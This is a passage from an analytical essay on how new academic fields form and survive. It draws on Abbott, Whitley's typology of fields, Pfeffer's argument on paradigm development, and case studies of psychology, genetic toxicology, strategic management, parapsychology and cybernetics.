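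Abbott's account implies that a new field with money but few students should weaken as its problem loses urgency, because its knowledge is tied to that problem. Turner's implies that the field can continue as long as someone pays for its results, and that its lack of departments is not a sign of failure. But until it trains its own researchers, it will have to recruit people trained in the disciplines, and that training will determine what its newcomers know when they arrive.

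### Holmwood's objection

Sociology, Abbott's own discipline, is a problem for his claim about portable knowledge. Sociologists share no single theory or object of study, and Krishnan reports a count of 30 to 40 subdisciplines. Many sociologists would once have readily called their subject the science of society, but Scott (2005), in *Sociology and Its Others*, found them more hesitant. Abbott compares sociology to a caravanserai, an inn where travellers from all directions stop for the night.

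In *Sociology's misfortune* (2010), the British sociologist John Holmwood challenges Abbott's explanation of why interdisciplinary fields lose out to disciplines. Abbott says their knowledge is too scattered and too close to particular problems. Holmwood answers that sociology has the same traits and is, in effect, internally interdisciplinary. If those traits made fields fail, sociology should have lost its departments long ago.

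Holmwood's objection seriously weakens the argument about knowledge. Abbott might reply that sociologists' knowledge is general, even when it is untidy, because they claim all of social life as their subject. But disciplines were supposed to have an advantage because their methods work on many problems, and claiming a wide subject doesn't provide such methods. The objection does much less damage to the argument about jobs, because sociology has majors to teach and departments that hire one another's graduates, which could keep it going whether or not its members agree. Hammarfelt reports a similar view from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who expected that when a discipline's theories are in crisis, its institutions can keep it alive until someone finds new ones.

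Holmwood was less confident that they would. British universities work under what he calls an audit culture, in which officials and managers measure research and press for practical results. He argued that sociology supplies concepts, methods and staff to the interdisciplinary area of applied social studies, but is less cohesive than economics, political science or anthropology, which also supply other fields. The line between sociology and applied social studies was blurring, and he feared that sociology would lose its identity.

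Rosenfeld (2010), in *Sociology: A View from the Diaspora*, replied to Holmwood from criminology, one of the fields sociologists helped to create. He pointed out that students still wanted sociology courses and that departments were still hiring, even in critical areas such as race and gender. The two may have disagreed because Holmwood wrote about Britain, where national research assessments weigh heavily on departments, whereas Rosenfeld worked in Missouri, where undergraduate majors give a department some protection. Healthy enrolments also don't fully answer Holmwood's worry, since a department can be full of students while its professors have less and less in common.

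Older disciplines absorbed public opinion research, which had very general methods but no academic posts of its own. Sociology survived with posts but little agreement among its members. These two cases suggest, but do not prove, that a field without posts is in more danger than one without agreement, even if its ideas are useful in other fields.

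## Richard Whitley on who controls scientific reputations

Abbott and Turner explain disciplines mainly by who gets academic jobs. But a hiring committee usually wants to know what other researchers think of a candidate, and those researchers may work in other departments or countries. The British sociologist Richard Whitley begins with their opinions. In *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984, second edition 2000), he treats each science as a way of organising work and asks how researchers direct one another even though most have different employers.

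Whitley uses the term reputational control for the power of a field's members to direct research by granting or withholding recognition. Nobody can order a university chemist to work on a particular problem, the way a car company can tell an engineer to redesign a brake, but she needs other chemists to think well of her work because their opinion affects her chances of a post, a grant or a prize. So she picks a problem that interests them and uses methods they trust. She also has to find something new, since nobody earns a reputation by repeating a known result, but not so new that other chemists see no use for it.

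Whitley had been working towards this idea for some years. In *Changes in the social and intellectual organisation of the sciences*, Whitley (1977) urged sociologists to study how social arrangements lead to particular types of knowledge. Social arrangements and knowledge can also change separately. In *Social organization of knowledge*, Hjørland (2007) gives the example of psychology, which the University of Copenhagen moved from the humanities to the social sciences in about 2002. The move presumably didn't change what the psychologists thought about topics such as memory.

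### Three conditions for reputational control

Whitley thinks a field's members can direct research in this way only under three conditions. One is that their good opinion brings jobs and resources. This isn't automatic. Leydesdorff (2009) points out in *Scientific Communication and Cognitive Codification* that scientific communities give out reputations and prizes, while university departments give out promotions and tenure. A company that promotes its chemists for their patents gives them little reason to care what a journal's referees think.

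The members must also set the standards of competence, both the skills a newcomer must learn and the tests work must pass. If outsiders can do the work equally well without the training, or if another field decides what counts as doing it properly, employers have no special reason to ask the members who is competent.

Finally, the members need a technical language for describing what they study and reporting what they find. Such a language makes it harder for outsiders to contribute, which is why hardly anyone outside physics has opinions about the spin of an electron. Management scholars write about leadership, strategy and motivation, which most people have opinions about, so a retired chief executive can write about the same subjects and may well sell more books. A technical vocabulary isn't enough by itself, though. Phrenologists had words such as "philoprogenitiveness", meaning the love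 of one's children, but George Combe still didn't get the university chair he wanted.

### Mutual dependence and task uncertainty

Fields that meet these conditions still differ in how tightly their members control one another. Whitley compares them by mutual dependence, which is how much researchers need one another's results, methods and approval to gain a reputation. He divides this into functional and strategic dependence. Functional dependence is how much researchers need to use colleagues' specific results and procedures for their own work to be accepted as competent. Strategic dependence is how much they need to persuade colleagues that their problem matters and their approach is right.

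Someone who works out the structure of a protein relies on techniques and data from dozens of other laboratories, so her functional dependence is high. But she needn't convince those laboratories that her protein is more important than theirs, as long as someone funds her work. By contrast, a German philosopher with his own system could ignore most of his colleagues' detailed findings, but he had to compete with the heads of rival schools to win people over to his whole way of doing philosophy.

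Dependence tends to grow when a few people control something that everyone needs, such as the only large telescope or the only journal that hiring committees respect. AI companies are in a similar position because they control much of the computing power that large experiments require. A researcher who fails to persuade one journal or funder can try another when there are many.

Whitley's other measure, task uncertainty, is how unpredictable research results are and how open their meaning is to dispute. Technical uncertainty is high when methods are unreliable or when competent people read the same result differently. Strategic uncertainty is high when researchers disagree about which problems are worth solving, so nobody can be sure which work will earn a reputation. For example, a biologist can now sequence a gene quite reliably but may still be unsure which gene to sequence.

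In *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science*, the Stanford organisation scholar Jeffrey Pfeffer (1993) quotes a 1982 essay by Whitley on how the predictability of results affects the way researchers work. When results are predictable, Whitley argues, researchers can plan a project in advance, divide it into specialised jobs and coordinate it across several employers. When results are unpredictable, local circumstances have more influence on what people study and how they study it. A doctoral student in such a field therefore learns what counts as good work largely from her supervisor, and may find that a nearby department disagrees.

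### Seven types of field

A field can be high or low on each of the four measures, which gives sixteen combinations. Whitley thought only seven of them would last. He ruled out the four that combine high functional dependence with high technical uncertainty, because researchers can't safely build on results that may be wrong. He also ruled out the four that combine low functional dependence with low technical uncertainty, because people who can trust one another's results will soon start to use them. The last combination he excluded was a field with unreliable methods whose members agree on priorities although none of them needs to persuade the others, because nothing would keep them in agreement.

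| Type of field | Functional dependence | Strategic dependence | Technical uncertainty | Strategic uncertainty | Whitley's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented adhocracy | Low | Low | High | High | Management studies, British sociology, literary studies |
| Polycentric oligarchy | Low | High | High | High | German philosophy, British social anthropology |
| Partitioned bureaucracy | Low | High | High | Low | Economics in Britain and America |
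| Professional adhocracy | High | Low | Low | High | Biomedical research, artificial intelligence |
| Polycentric profession | High | High | Low | High | Experimental physiology, mathematics in continental Europe |
| Technologically integrated bureaucracy | High | Low | Low | Low | Twentieth-century chemistry |
| Conceptually integrated bureaucracy | High | High | Low | Low | Physics since 1945 |

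The book names these seven ideal types, but Engwall (1995), in *Management research*, credits Whitley with nine possible ones.

The names come from the study of organisations. An adhocracy works from project to project with few fixed rules, a polycentric field has several competing centres, and a bureaucracy in this sense is a field whose work is predictable and well coordinated. In the table, "artificial intelligence" means the small field of the early 1980s, so we can infer little about machine learning today from its position.

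Economists agree closely on their basic theory and on how to train students in it, but their studies of actual economies often give conflicting results. Whitley thought they coped by keeping theory at the prestigious centre of the field and applied work further out, where an awkward finding did less damage. *Is there a Reputational Hierarchy in Management?* (2007), a post on the economics and management blog Organizations and Markets, groups economics with physics because both have a clear hierarchy of people and problems. The grouping is reasonable as a contrast with management, but it leaves out Whitley's point that physicists can settle disputes by experiment far more often than economists can by looking at the economy.

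### Particle physics and management studies

In 1964 Peter Higgs and several other physicists proposed a mechanism that implied a particle nobody had seen. In 2012 two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced that they had found it. Functional dependence was very high. Members of both teams relied on an accelerator, detectors and software that thousands of other people had built, and a 2015 paper combining the teams' measurements of the particle's mass had 5,154 authors. Strategic dependence was also high, because no other accelerator could do the experiment and anyone who wanted to use this one differently had to convince CERN's committees.

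Technical uncertainty was low by the standards of most research. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only when chance alone would produce such a strong signal less than about once in 3.5 million tries, and both teams accepted this rule before they looked. Strategic uncertainty was low too, since nearly everyone agreed that finding the particle, or showing that it didn't exist, was worth the money. They have since agreed much less about what to build next, so a field's position in the table can change after a success.

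A management researcher who wants to know why nurses leave one hospital more often than another could send out a questionnaire, spend a year on the wards or build an economic model of pay. Whichever she chooses, her findings may not hold at a third hospital, and a colleague who prefers another method may doubt them. She needs few of her colleagues' results to get started. If a journal that favours psychology rejects her paper, she can try one that favours sociology, or write a book for hospital managers.

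Haridimos Tsoukas, in *Refining common sense* (1994), describes management studies in much this way, as a field of often disconnected problems whose members include consultants and sometimes practising managers. *Organizations and Markets* attributes the lack of hierarchy to the absence of exemplary solutions, meaning solved problems that everyone learns from and imitates. Pfeffer cites a 1982 survey that gives some idea of the strategic uncertainty. It asked 105 people what organisational researchers should study over the next ten to fifteen years. They made 146 suggestions, 106 of which came from only one person each.

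If Whitley is right, it should be easy to start a new specialty in management but hard to get the rest of the field to care about it. A few like-minded people can found a journal without persuading anyone else, but others can ignore it. In particle physics, a new line of experiments needs approval from the people who control the accelerator, and they may prefer to use it for something else. Once they approve it, though, the newcomers have money, equipment and colleagues who will use their results.

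### Borrowed techniques, machines and readers

Whitley's second condition implies that the members of a field can lose control of their standards if they depend too heavily on another field. When political scientists began to borrow mathematical models from economics, economists were the best judges of whether they had used the models properly. Pfeffer notes that political science came last for internal agreement in a survey published in 1972, but by the early 1990s he thought it had become one of the more unified social sciences. Political scientists had adopted economists' methods and also their assumptions, including that people calculate their own interests. A political scientist who thought institutions or loyalty explained more now had to argue against colleagues who regarded the economists' approach as simply good science.

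Researchers who borrow equipment face a different difficulty, because its owners decide how it is used. In the 1970s chemists and biologists at Stanford wanted to use the intense X-rays from a particle collider, which physicists had built to study collisions between electrons and their antiparticles. The physicists decided when the collider ran and at what energy. After they discovered a new particle there in November 1974, they often ran it at lower energies, which suited their experiments but gave the X-ray users much less usable radiation. Borrowing the collider let the X-ray researchers start work they could not have paid for themselves, but for several years they had to fit it around the physicists' experiments. They later obtained running time of their own, and eventually the whole machine.

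A field can also depend on another field's readers. A health economist who wants doctors to change what they prescribe has to publish in medical journals, whose referees will ask about patients and side effects before economic theory. If her university rewards these publications, she may gradually stop writing for economists.

Researchers can often borrow methods from another field without harming their own. Most psychologists use statistics that statisticians developed, but statisticians don't decide which questions about the mind are interesting. This example shows why Whitley separates control over standards of competence from control over standards of significance. A field whose members give up some control over standards of competence can keep its own research agenda. It is in much more trouble if researchers from the other field also decide which results matter, as they may when they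 sit on the committees that award its grants or posts.

### Have disciplines already lost control?

Abbott's account of why disciplines last rests mainly on the social sciences. But Whitley argued that in many natural sciences, control through academic disciplines had already broken down and nothing stable had replaced it.

A researcher who studies how tumours escape the immune system might have a doctorate in biochemistry, work in a medical school's pathology department and publish in journals of immunology and cancer research. Her funding agency would want progress on cancer and wouldn't mind whether biochemistry prospered. Her head of department and most biochemists probably couldn't judge her work in detail. Her reputation would depend on a few hundred specialists with doctorates in half a dozen subjects, and ten years later it might depend on a different group.

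Abbott and Whitley disagree less than this suggests, because Abbott writes mostly about who hires researchers and Whitley about who judges them. Abbott also made an exception for biology. The tumour researcher and most of the people who judge her still have doctorates in familiar disciplines, so the disciplines have kept more control over training than over what scientists do afterwards.

Abbott and Whitley would still disagree about a new specialty that has no departments. Abbott would consider it weak until it can offer its students jobs, whereas Whitley would say its members may direct research for years from posts in other people's departments, provided that those departments respect the reputations the specialists award. Biomedical specialties seem to do this regularly. But the arrangement depends on funders and employers whom the specialists don't control, and if these start to listen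 to somebody else, the specialists have no departments of their own to support them.

### Pfeffer's warning

Pfeffer thought management scholars were in danger for a different reason. His subject was organisation studies, which deals with how firms, hospitals and other organisations work. In a 1992 lecture, published the following year, he told his colleagues that they disagreed too much and that stronger fields would take advantage of it.

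Pfeffer used the term "paradigm development" for how far a field's members agree on theories, methods and questions. The concept overlaps with Whitley's task uncertainty. He based his case on earlier studies. Janice Lodahl and Gerald Gordon had found that the physical sciences received far more money than the social sciences, from both universities and outside funders, even after they accounted for the size and quality of departments. Pfeffer and William Moore then studied budgets on two campuses of a large state university. Departments in fields with more agreement did better in both grants and budgets, even after they accounted for how powerful each department already was.

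Disagreement also seems to change how researchers get ahead. Journals typically accepted 60 per cent or more of papers in the physical and biological sciences, but 20 per cent or less in sociology, psychology, anthropology and political science, where there was more disagreement. Two referees' recommendations on the same social science paper correlated at only about 0.25, so an author's success depended a good deal on who the referees were. In fields with less agreement, a university was also more likely to benefit from having someone on the National Science Foundation's advisory board. Pfeffer concluded that researchers in these fields have more reason to spend time on useful contacts and less reason to spend it on research, which makes agreement even harder to reach.

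Pfeffer's prediction about takeovers follows from this. A field with little agreement imports theories from one with more, and researchers in the two fields begin to dispute where the border lies. If this goes far enough, Pfeffer writes, the weaker field "simply disappears". Researchers may still study its questions, but they won't necessarily answer them as its members would have.

Pfeffer thought that some fields agree more than others partly because small groups had gained control of their journals and associations and imposed their standards. He did not think the subject matter fully explained the difference, since economists and sociologists both study people. When President-elect Bill Clinton put Robert Reich in charge of his economic transition team in 1992, economists complained that Reich was a lawyer without a doctorate in economics. Management's main scholarly association, by contrast,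 chose its officers and editors to represent different regions, theories and career stages. Pfeffer found this attractive but thought it unlikely to produce agreement. He would accept several theories and methods as long as people agreed on the main questions and on some way to settle disputes.

Many of Pfeffer's colleagues disliked his argument. In a 1994 reply in the same journal, Albert Cannella and Ramona Paetzold objected to the idea that an elite should enforce a single paradigm. They held that researchers build knowledge by arguing with one another, and that enforced agreement could exclude ideas a field will need later. In "Style as Theory" (1995), John Van Maanen, who had studied police officers by working alongside them, called Pfeffer's views "insufferably smug". He pointed to Karl Weick's essays, which had influenced the whole field but were nothing like standard research papers,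 and which a committee intent on uniform methods might well have rejected.

These replies are persuasive about the drawbacks of agreement, but they do little to rebut Pfeffer's evidence that agreement helps a department get money. That evidence is limited, though, because governments also fund physics for the weapons and electronics it has given them, and they might do so even if physicists disagreed more.

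The claim that weakness leads to takeover is harder to defend. Pfeffer searched three databases of articles and found that sociologists and psychologists referred to economics far more often than economists referred to them, but he gave only raw counts, without the size of each database. He also reported that citations to economists in the *American Sociological Review* rose by 650 per cent during the 1970s and then stopped rising. James Baron and Michael Hannan, who had counted those citations, thought that economists and sociologists had influenced each other very little.

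No one took over management studies either. More than thirty years later, business schools still have management departments that hire people with doctorates in management, probably because they have plenty of students to teach, as sociology departments do. And agreement doesn't guarantee independence, as the fate of public opinion research showed. A shared method may even make a field easier to absorb, because members of the absorbing discipline know exactly what to learn.

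### How well does the scheme hold up?

Scholars have cited Whitley's scheme far more often than they have tested it. *An empirical investigation of the Tribes and their Territories* (2018), a quantitative study of how research specialties differ, suggested that his ideas might explain some of its results, but noted that those ideas had received little empirical validation.

One reason is that his four measures have no units. Functional dependence might be measured by counting how often researchers cite one another, but the count would not separate citations that the work depends on from those added out of politeness. Agreement is easier to measure. Pfeffer describes several attempts, including the length of dissertations and the longest chain of university courses in which each is required for the next. Physics students must take mechanics before quantum mechanics, whereas sociology students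 can take many of their courses in any order. For the seven fields in the earlier survey, a scale that he and Moore built from such indicators correlated above 0.8 with professors' own rankings, which is encouraging, though seven fields is a small sample.

Even a good measure of agreement would cover only part of Whitley's scheme. His distinction between technical and strategic uncertainty is useful for describing fields like biomedicine, where researchers largely trust one another's techniques but often disagree about what to study. A single score for agreement would hide this difference. The reasoning can also become circular, because if an analyst rates physics low in uncertainty on the grounds that physicists agree, the rating can't then explain why they agree.

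The types also describe whole fields, and a field's specialties may have little in common. Pfeffer gives an example from his own field. Population ecologists of organisations, who study why firms of a certain kind appear and die out, mostly used one statistical method and agreed about which problems came next. They worried that other people would make their results obsolete within a year, a worry common in physics but rare in management. In Whitley's table, they would still fall under fragmented adhocracy with the rest of their field. This is a problem for studying new fields, because a new field usually begins as a specialty inside a larger one and may be organised quite differently from it.

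Leydesdorff makes the more basic objection that accounts describing a specialty by how its members are organised can't be sufficient, because ideas vary independently of organisation. He lists Whitley's book among these accounts. This is a little unfair to Whitley, whose concept of task uncertainty is partly about the results themselves. But two fields with the same organisation may have different histories because only one makes a discovery. Leydesdorff would study people, texts and ideas separately, then see how far they change together.

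Another objection to Whitley's claim that social arrangements shape knowledge is that the subject may shape the arrangements. Physicists may find it easier to agree than people who study hospitals, however their field is organised, because electrons are all alike and hospitals differ. Pfeffer compared economists with sociologists to meet this objection, since both study people, but economists may have kept to the parts of human behaviour that are easiest to measure, such as prices. A fairer test would follow one field as its organisation changed and its subject stayed the same. Political science comes close, but political scientists also changed their methods and many of their questions in the same decades.

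## New fields as movements seeking admission

Whitley compared existing fields and wrote less about how people start new ones. Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, studied why experimental psychology, the laboratory study of the mind, began to grow in Germany in the 1870s, when scholars in several countries had worked with similar ideas for decades. They concluded that the ideas for a new science are usually available in several places long before the field grows, and that it grows when people see in those ideas a new occupation, with its own name and posts they can hope to get.

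In the 1830s the physiologist Ernst Weber measured how much heavier a weight must be before someone notices the difference. In 1860 Gustav Fechner, a former professor of physics, published a set of methods for measuring sensations. Readers who admired this work couldn't become psychologists, because nobody employed psychologists. Then Wilhelm Wundt opened a psychological laboratory at Leipzig in 1879, and students came from much of Europe and from America to train there.

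### How Wundt combined two jobs

Wundt had studied medicine and spent 17 years teaching at Heidelberg, mostly physiology. German universities had created many chairs of physiology in mid-century, but fairly young men now held them. When the Heidelberg chair became vacant in 1871, the university gave it to someone else. Philosophy had more openings. Wundt became a professor of philosophy at Zurich in 1874 and at Leipzig the following year.

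The move helped his career but threatened his standing, because laboratory science had become more prestigious than philosophy. So he kept doing experiments and applied them to perception, attention and other subjects that philosophers had traditionally discussed. Ben-David and Collins call this role hybridization, in which someone moves into a new job but keeps the methods and standards of the old one, creating a role that combines the two. They contrast it with idea hybridization, in which a scholar combines ideas from different fields without trying to create a new kind of job. They think idea hybridization seldom leads to a lasting movement.

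In their view, physiologists would do as Wundt did only if physiology and philosophy were both academic careers, philosophy offered better chances of a chair, and physiology had more prestige. Only Germany met all three conditions. Britain had few university posts in either subject, and Francis Galton, who studied differences in mental ability, lived on private means. In France, a small Parisian elite held the main posts, and an ambitious scholar could study the mind as one of several interests without calling himself a psychologist. Wundt's American students brought the role of psychologist home while colleges were turning into research universities, and by 1900 North America had about forty psychological laboratories.

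The historian Mitchell Ash doubted that this explanation fitted anyone except Wundt. In *Academic Politics in the History of Science* (1980), he looked at what became of the 17 assistants Wundt had counted by 1909. Five ended up teaching at Leipzig and four abroad, while only three obtained permanent posts at other German-speaking universities. The other five apparently didn't go into psychology. The 13 scholars who wrote a second thesis with Wundt, the usual qualification for a German professorship, did better, and six of them found posts elsewhere in Germany. But by Ash's count Carl Stumpf, who ran the psychological institute in Berlin, produced only eleven psychologists in 27 years.

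Most of the German posts were still in philosophy. In 1913 more than a hundred philosophers signed a petition against giving philosophy chairs to experimental psychologists. Wundt opposed separating psychology from philosophy, partly because psychologists would have lost their claim to those chairs. German psychology students had no national degree examination of their own until 1941.

Ben-David and Collins therefore give a better explanation of how Wundt combined two roles than of how others found work in the new one. They may also have exaggerated the importance of his career worries, since he was already calling for an experimental psychology in 1862, nine years before Heidelberg passed him over. People change fields for other reasons too, and many of the physicists who moved into molecular biology seem to have wanted a new problem more than a vacant professorship. The claim that new ideas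 need jobs to grow into a field has held up better. American and German psychologists started with much the same methods, but the field grew faster in America, where universities were creating posts.

### Frickel and Gross's four propositions

Ben-David and Collins concentrated on individual careers, whereas Frickel and Gross ask what happens when many discontented scholars act together. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme that other scholars resist, so researchers who take up an uncontroversial topic don't form a movement, however many there are. Members of a movement want some of the posts, money and attention that other scholars have, which is why Frickel and Gross compare them with political protesters. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because a scholar who joins usually risks her reputation rather than prison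 and spends most of her time on ordinary academic work such as organising conferences and editing journals.

They offer four propositions about the conditions that help such movements. The table restates each as a testable claim. The last column lists possible evidence against each claim, inferred from their wording.

| Condition | Testable claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Discontented high-status scholars | Movements are more likely to begin where eminent scholars object to the dominant approach | Movements begin just as often where only junior or marginal scholars object |
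| Jobs and other resources | Movements whose members can get posts, money and prestige are more likely to succeed | Well-supported movements collapse as often as poor ones |
| Places to find recruits | Movements with members in doctoral departments and laboratories are more likely to succeed | Movements without such places do equally well when they have similar resources |
| Appealing framing | Movements succeed more often when members connect their ideas to the concerns of the wider field | Outsiders' reactions to the early arguments don't predict later success |

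Only the claim about discontented scholars concerns how movements begin. Eminent scholars can risk annoying their colleagues, and students and editors are likely to listen to them. One of Frickel and Gross's examples is Harold Garfinkel, who had studied under Talcott Parsons, then the leading American theorist of sociology. Parsons thought shared norms hold society together. Garfinkel wanted to know how people make sense of everyday situations to begin with, and his followers built a school of research on that question. Newcomers may also be dissatisfied. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a blog post on the theory, mentions women and African American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found the prevailing wisdom didn't fit their experience.

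When academic jobs are short, young scholars who can't find posts have more reason to rebel, but their movement will struggle unless some of them eventually get secure ones. Frickel and Gross, drawing on Randall Collins's later work, argue that an intellectual community can follow only a few positions at a time, so a movement may fail because a rival already has the audience. They also expect movements to start more easily in fields where people work independently, but to become established more easily where people work closely together. Whitley's comparison of management studies with particle physics suggests much the same.

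Frickel and Gross use the term micromobilization contexts for places where members of a movement regularly meet potential recruits. Doctoral programmes are especially good ones because students spend years there with their thesis supervisors. Framing is how members describe their ideas to people who haven't joined. Members may tell other scholars what kind of researcher they could become, give the movement a history with founders and early struggles, and explain what its competitors get wrong.

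Understanding Society objects that this is more a set of generalisations about what helps or hinders movements than a general theory. Knowing that jobs help, for example, doesn't tell us how a particular group got them. That description is fair, but the generalisations would still be useful if true.

### The case of genetic toxicology

Frickel's book *Chemical Consequences* (2004) had already described one movement in detail, that of the genetic toxicologists who organised themselves in the United States around 1970. Genetic toxicologists test whether chemicals damage genes. As in psychology, the main idea was much older than the field. In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach and J. M. Robson found in Edinburgh that mustard gas causes mutations in fruit flies. For the next twenty-five years, geneticists mostly used such chemicals to produce mutants to study, and few asked what the chemicals in food, medicines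 and pesticides might be doing to people.

The book came out a year before the four propositions, so applying them to its case is partly inference. The discontented scholars were clearly Alexander Hollaender and the colleagues with whom he founded the Environmental Mutagen Society in 1969. They thought that geneticists had neglected a danger to future generations that ordinary safety tests would miss. Hollaender was then 70 and had made the biology division of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee a major centre for research on radiation and genes. Frickel and Gross expect movements with ties to public causes to have older leaders, who can more safely risk their careers.

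Hollaender's position also gave the movement resources. Oak Ridge housed an information centre that collected studies of chemicals suspected of causing mutations, and a new federal institute for environmental health hired several of the researchers. It is hard to tell how much the founders' prestige mattered in itself, because they also had laboratories.

Few universities taught the subject, so the society found recruits at its meetings and ran workshops on how to do the tests. A cheap method that Bruce Ames developed at Berkeley in the early 1970s made recruiting and training much easier, because a toxicologist could learn it without changing departments. A researcher takes bacteria that can't grow without a particular nutrient, exposes them to a chemical, withholds the nutrient and counts the colonies that grow anyway. Each colony comes from a bacterium that has mutated, so a chemical that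 produces many more colonies than appear without it probably causes mutations.

The founders presented chemical mutation as an environmental health problem that no single discipline could solve. Geneticists could see a practical use for their skills in it, and toxicologists a new kind of safety test. Many members cared about pollution, but Frickel found that the society's leaders avoided open campaigning because they wanted other scientists and government officials to trust the society's advice.

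The case fits all four propositions, but this is weak support for them because Frickel already knew the case well when he helped write them. The propositions also don't specify what kind of success to expect. Genetic toxicologists gained a society, journals, standard tests, and jobs in government and industry, but hardly any departments of their own. Frickel calls the result an interdiscipline. Frickel and Gross set out to explain how movements achieve "some level of institutional stability", so their theory would count both this outcome and a field with hundreds of departments as successes.

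### How strategic management won a place in business schools

Some scholars start a movement because they want regular posts in existing schools. Donald Hambrick and Ming-Jer Chen, who both work in strategic management, described that field's movement in "New Academic Fields as Admittance-Seeking Social Movements" (2008). Strategic management is the study of why some firms do better than others and what their top managers can do about it.

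For decades, many American business schools ended their degrees with a course called business policy. Students discussed the problems of real companies, often with a senior professor from another subject or a former executive. The teachers published little research, and their colleagues in finance or marketing didn't think of policy as a research field. In 1977 Dan Schendel and Charles Hofer organised a conference in Pittsburgh to change this, and the resulting book proposed a new name, strategic management. The *Strategic Management Journal* followed in 1980 and a scholarly society in 1981.

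Hambrick and Chen think the founders of a new field must differentiate it from its neighbours, mobilise enough people to act together, and win legitimacy from the scholars who already control posts and journals. The strategists could differentiate themselves fairly easily because few people did research on the firm as a whole, which was an important problem. Finance professors studied investments, and marketing professors studied customers. Mobilisation was easier because the policy course already existed. Its teachers were scattered across many schools but shared an interest in a better reputation, and the conferences and the journal let them work for it together.

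To win legitimacy, strategy researchers adopted the theories and methods of more respected fields. They began to compare large numbers of firms statistically instead of describing one at a time. Michael Porter's *Competitive Strategy* (1980) used industrial economics, which studies competition within industries, to explain why some industries are more profitable than others. Finance professors who might have dismissed a collection of company stories could recognise this work as research.

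Frickel and Gross's discontented scholars want to change what their colleagues believe, whereas the strategists mostly wanted their colleagues to accept them. Scholars seeking acceptance have less reason to attack the dominant approach and more reason to show that they can meet its standards.

But standing out makes it harder to be accepted. Suppose a strategist uses an economist's models and data. Economists will take her seriously, but her dean may wonder why the school doesn't hire an economist instead. If she invents methods that no economist recognises, the dean may wonder whether her work is research at all. The strategists largely avoided both problems by answering their own questions with borrowed methods. In Whitley's terms, they borrowed standards of competence but kept their own standards of significance.

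Imitation hurt some of the people it was meant to help. A teacher who was good at discussing a company's problems with executives couldn't necessarily publish a statistical study of two hundred firms. As business schools began to judge strategists by their articles, such teachers became less likely to get the posts.

Abbott or Turner could explain the result more simply. Students had to take the policy course, so business schools needed someone to teach it, regardless of what strategists did to win respect. Genetic toxicologists had no required course and got hardly any departments, despite their eminent founders and useful tests. But strategists didn't get many departments either. They usually work in management departments, alongside the people whose disagreements worried Pfeffer. The course can explain why schools employed someone to teach strategy, but it had existed for decades before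 schools started to want researchers for the job. Hambrick and Chen's account better explains that change.

### Fuller's reversal

Hambrick and Chen treat the older fields as hosts and the new one as an applicant. Steve Fuller, a philosopher and sociologist of knowledge at the University of Warwick, thinks they have the order wrong. In essays such as "Deviant Interdisciplinarity" (2010), he argues that inquiry across boundaries comes first and that disciplines are only "holding patterns", in which scholars agree to keep to certain questions and methods for a while because this makes teaching and research easier. In his view, scholars go wrong when they start to believe that the world itself has these divisions.

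Wundt's career gives this some support. He wanted psychology to remain part of philosophy, and from 1900 he published ten volumes on language, myth, law and custom, subjects he believed experiments alone couldn't explain. Most later experimental psychologists ignored these volumes. They kept the laboratory work but gave up the larger project, as Fuller would expect of people settling into a discipline.

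Biochemistry fits Fuller's account less well, because the disciplines clearly came first. In a 2005 report on interdisciplinary research, the National Academies describe how partnerships between researchers from different disciplines grew into a new field. They note that founders of such fields usually trained in one of the "parent" disciplines and were often uncomfortable taking on a new professional identity. Fuller could reply that chemistry and biology had themselves separated from broader kinds of inquiry, but one can say this of almost any subject by going back far enough.

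It is also odd to call an arrangement temporary when it has lasted more than a century. Fuller could accept Abbott's explanation of why it has lasted, because Fuller's main point is about what disciplines deserve. For example, the survival of economics departments doesn't show that economic questions are separate from political ones. The two disagree more about history, since Abbott thinks disciplines generate most interdisciplinary work, while Fuller thinks disciplines are what remains of such work.

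### The missing failures

Researchers are more likely to write about a movement that succeeded, because it leaves behind journals, archives and people who care about its history. This can make an irrelevant condition look important. Suppose a historian studies ten successful movements and finds that eight had eminent founders, while 90 other movements failed and nobody studied them. If 72 of the failures also had eminent founders, then 8 of the 80 movements with such founders succeeded, as did 2 of the 20 without them. Both rates are 10 per cent, so eminence made no difference. If only 18 of the failures had eminent founders, the success rates would be about 31 per cent with them and 3 per cent without, and eminence would matter a great deal. The historian cannot tell which is true from the ten successes alone.

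Frickel and Gross were aware of the problem and used unsuccessful movements as well as successful ones. But they chose their cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases can't show how often it is wrong. Frickel told Muehlhauser that he would like to see more studies that compare movements. The objection applies more strongly to Hambrick and Chen, who built their argument around one success in their own field. Ben-David and Collins do better because they tried to explain why psychology did not take off in Britain and France. Still, with three conditions and only four countries, an explanation that fits is fairly easy to find.

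Parapsychology, the study of telepathy and similar powers, never gained a regular place in universities, despite some academic support. J. B. Rhine began his experiments at Duke University around 1930 with the backing of William McDougall, an eminent psychologist who had come from Harvard. Rhine had a laboratory, private donors and students, and he used statistics, as other psychologists did. He founded a journal in 1937. The American Association for the Advancement of Science admitted the parapsychologists' association as an affiliate in 1969, but by then Rhine had retired and Duke had ended its connection with his laboratory.

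The parapsychologists thus met most of Frickel and Gross's conditions, at least for a time. The obvious explanation for their failure is that other researchers couldn't reliably repeat their results. Frickel and Gross can't easily use this explanation, because they assume that scholars accept ideas through social processes and not because the ideas are true. They could say instead that the movement's framing didn't appeal to psychologists. But if the only evidence of bad framing is that a movement failed, the claim about framing can never be proved wrong. Testing it would require recording how outsiders reacted to the framing before anyone knew whether the movement would succeed.

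Cybernetics failed in a different way. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used the name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Between 1946 and 1953, the Macy Foundation paid for ten conferences that brought together mathematicians, engineers, brain researchers and anthropologists, including John von Neumann and Margaret Mead. Despite the movement's famous supporters, funding and appealing message, few universities opened departments of cybernetics, and engineers, computer scientists and biologists adopted the parts they could use. Ben-David and Collins's work offers an explanation, which is that young cyberneticians still had to get jobs in other fields.

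As with public opinion research, it is hard to say whether cybernetics failed. Researchers would consider the movement a success if they counted its influential ideas, but not if they counted its academic posts. Those who compare many movements need to choose one of these measures before they look at the results.

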